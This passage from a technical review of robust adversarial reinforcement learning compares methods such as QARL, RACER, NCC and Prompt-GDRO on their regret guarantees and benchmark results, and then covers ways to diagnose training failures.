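Kamalaruban and colleagues then tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks, with five training runs of 500,000 steps each. The executed action was 90 percent the policy's choice and 10 percent the adversary's. When mass and friction changed, policies trained with the Langevin method generally kept more of their return than those trained with gradient play or with extragradient steps, which look one step ahead. The comparison somewhat favoured the Langevin method because its grid search covered 24 combinations of exploration settings per task, while each alternative's covered six.

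In practice, the method is close to gradient play with fading noise. K stays at one for about the first 69,000 updates, and by then the noise has fallen to about 3 percent of its initial level. The method returns the last set of weights rather than a sample of policies from the whole run. The paper does not prove a regret bound for either network.

### Strengthening the adversary gradually

Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, start training with an adversary that acts largely at random. Their method, QARL, rewards the adversary both for acting randomly and for harming the policy, and a temperature parameter sets the balance between the two. During training, QARL lowers the temperature as far as it can while keeping the policy's return above a chosen minimum.

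Reddi and colleagues compared several methods on 15 simulated control tasks. The table gives each method's average change relative to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning method, trained without an adversary.

| Training method | Return against a new adversary | Return under changed dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| QARL | +4.2% | +48.7% |
| RARL | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| Langevin dynamics | −16.6% | +20.0% |
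| Fixed schedule of rising adversary strength | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Automatic schedule of rising force limits | −14.7% | −3.3% |

Only QARL improved on SAC in both tests. Reddi and colleagues attribute the other methods' weaker results to forces so strong that they prevented the policy from learning. In a maze where the adversary controls the wind, a four-legged robot trained with QARL learned to anchor itself with one leg and could withstand four times the force used in training. RARL failed to solve the task.

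If the policy never gets good enough, the floor can also stop the adversary from reaching full strength. The final search should therefore use an adversary that gets no reward for randomness. QARL's adversary still learns by gradient updates and has no regret guarantee.

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) weakens the adversary only when the robot is already in a risky state. Its method, RACER, builds on QARL and changes the adversary's reward to −(r + R(s)), where r is the policy's reward. The risk R(s) is positive when the robot crosses hand-set limits, such as a minimum torso height. The adversary therefore gains less from keeping the robot on the ground. RACER also penalises disagreement between SAC's two value estimates, because SAC uses the lower one, which becomes far too pessimistic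 when an adversary makes the two estimates diverge.

With R(s) added to the adversary's reward, the two players' losses no longer sum to zero. If the discounted risk over an episode totals at most ρ, even an adversary that is optimal for its new reward can leave the policy's return up to ρ above its true worst case, so the adversary's regret in the original game can be as high as ρ. In practice the adversary is another gradient learner, and its regret has no proven bound.

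RACER trains for 200 rounds. In each round, each player gets five episodes of at most 500 steps, for a total of at most a million steps. Against a new adversary, the resulting policies earned an average of 300 on a walker task, compared with 258 for RARL and 254 for QARL. On a hopper task, RACER averaged 190, RARL 153 and QARL 145. But each average covers only five training runs, and RACER's hopper results had a standard deviation of 191, so the difference on that task could easily be due to chance.

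### Weighting a pool of environments

The environment player can have a regret guarantee if it chooses probabilities over a fixed list of environments instead of the weights of a network. For any policy, the expected return is linear in these probabilities, so the standard regret bounds for convex losses apply to the environment player.

*An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) uses this form to train policies on a buffer of game levels. Its method, NCC, draws training levels according to the environment player's probabilities. It then scores the policy on every level in the buffer and takes a projected gradient step that shifts probability towards the levels with high scores. The score can be the negative of the return, as in the robust problem, or the level's "regret", the gap between the best possible return on that level and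 the policy's own. An entropy bonus keeps the probabilities spread out. The environment player takes much larger steps than the policy, so its probabilities stay close to a best response to the current policy.

Monette and colleagues prove that NCC takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ iterations to find a nearly stationary policy, meaning one where the gradient of the worst-case objective has size at most ε. This is a convergence guarantee rather than a regret bound, and it does not show that the policy is good. Training a network can stop at a poor policy like "always b" in the earlier example with two decision states.

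A regret bound for the environment player would give a lower bound on the policy mixture's return in every listed environment. Suppose there are n environments with returns between 0 and 1, and the environment player uses the multiplicative rule, whose average regret is at most about √(ln n / T). By definition, the robust value M of the mixture of all T policies equals the average training return A minus the environment player's average regret. With 1,000 environments and 10,000 rounds, the mixture therefore earns at least A − 0.026 in every listed environment. This holds even if the policy network trains badly, because bad training lowers A. The guarantee covers only the listed environments and requires the policy's return in each of them in every round. Even one episode per environment per round would take ten million episodes in total, and estimating the returns from episodes adds sampling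 error.

In practice, Monette and colleagues depart from their theory. On most tasks they keep replacing low-scoring levels with new ones, and their best results on XLand-Minigrid, a set of grid-world tasks, came from a different score that favours levels of intermediate difficulty. With this score the players' losses no longer cancel, so the convergence theorem does not apply. The score based on a level's regret did best on the hardest solvable levels of a maze task, but it solves a slightly different problem. It minimises the largest gap between the policy's return and the best possible return, instead of maximising the lowest return.

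*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to language models. Its method, Prompt-GDRO, sorts mathematics problems into bins by how often the model has recently solved them. It then gives more weight to bins with high losses, using a version of EXP3P, a no-regret rule for players who see only some of the losses. On models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, the method raised the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts by 9.7, 13.1 and 9.0 percent, relative to standard training.

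Panaganti and colleagues prove a no-regret guarantee for an idealised version with an entropy bonus, but the result has two limits as a guarantee of robustness. First, the bins change as the model improves, so "the worst bin in hindsight" is not a fixed set of problems. Second, the loss is the training objective with its sign reversed, plus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The objective compares each answer with the average for the same problem, so at the start of an update it averages to zero for both easy and hard problems. Low regret on this loss therefore does not imply a high success rate on the hardest problems.

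### How training fails and how to detect it

When training **cycles**, the policy's return rises and falls repeatedly without lasting improvement. Saving both networks at regular intervals and running every saved policy against every saved adversary can show whether this is happening. A cycling policy does well against recent adversaries but loses to some older ones that earlier policies could handle. The 2024 survey links this forgetting to optimising the policy too far against one frozen adversary. Taking fewer policy steps per round and training on the pool both help.

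**An undertrained adversary** is easy to miss because the training returns look excellent. The test is to freeze the policy and keep training the adversary. If the return continues to fall, the earlier figures overstated the policy's robustness. It also helps to train the adversary in the same way against a policy known to be fragile. If it cannot break that policy, its failure to break a better one is only weak evidence of robustness. The remedy is to give the adversary more updates per round and occasionally restart it from new weights.

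The same problem can go unnoticed in recorded data, where a high return may only mean that the recorded opponent was weak. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (Tang, Cheng and Kumar, 2025) trains policies on recorded games without further play. In one of its games, a risky action can lead to a payoff of 15, but against the best opponent it does so only 10 percent of the time and otherwise leads to at most 5. Its worst-case expected payoff is therefore 6, while a safe action always yields 8. An earlier method ignores these probabilities and overvalues the risky action. The paper's method instead estimates the expected payoff against the opponent's best reply, and it had the highest average worst-case return over five small games. It has no adversary that learns alongside the policy, so adversary regret doesn't arise. Its estimates still depend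 on the data covering the opponent's strong moves, as the 100,000 random games in these tests did.

When the adversary is too strong, the policy's return stays near its minimum and most episodes end in the same kind of failure. Wu and colleagues found this pattern in RARL's training data for the walker, where the robot was often low, tilted and barely moving. Tasks with rare rewards are especially vulnerable because the adversary can easily prevent the policy from ever receiving one.

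One way to find the cause is to freeze the adversary and train a new policy against it, starting from one that already performs well without disturbances. If the new policy succeeds, the task is possible and the original policy was trained against the adversary too early. Training the policy alone first, or strengthening the adversary gradually, should then help. If the new policy also fails, the permitted forces may be too large for any policy to handle. Reducing them makes training possible, but the final policy is robust only to the smaller forces.

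A policy can overfit to the adversary it trained with, beating that one but losing to others of the same strength. In the two-action example, training only against w = 1 leads to "always action 1", which earns nothing at w = 0. Testing the policy against adversaries trained from other random starting weights reveals the problem, and so does changing mass or friction in ways the training adversary could not. Pinto and colleagues avoid a fixed adversary because of this overfitting. A single adversary that keeps learning may still use only one kind of attack, so it is safer to train several from different starting weights and add them all to the pool.
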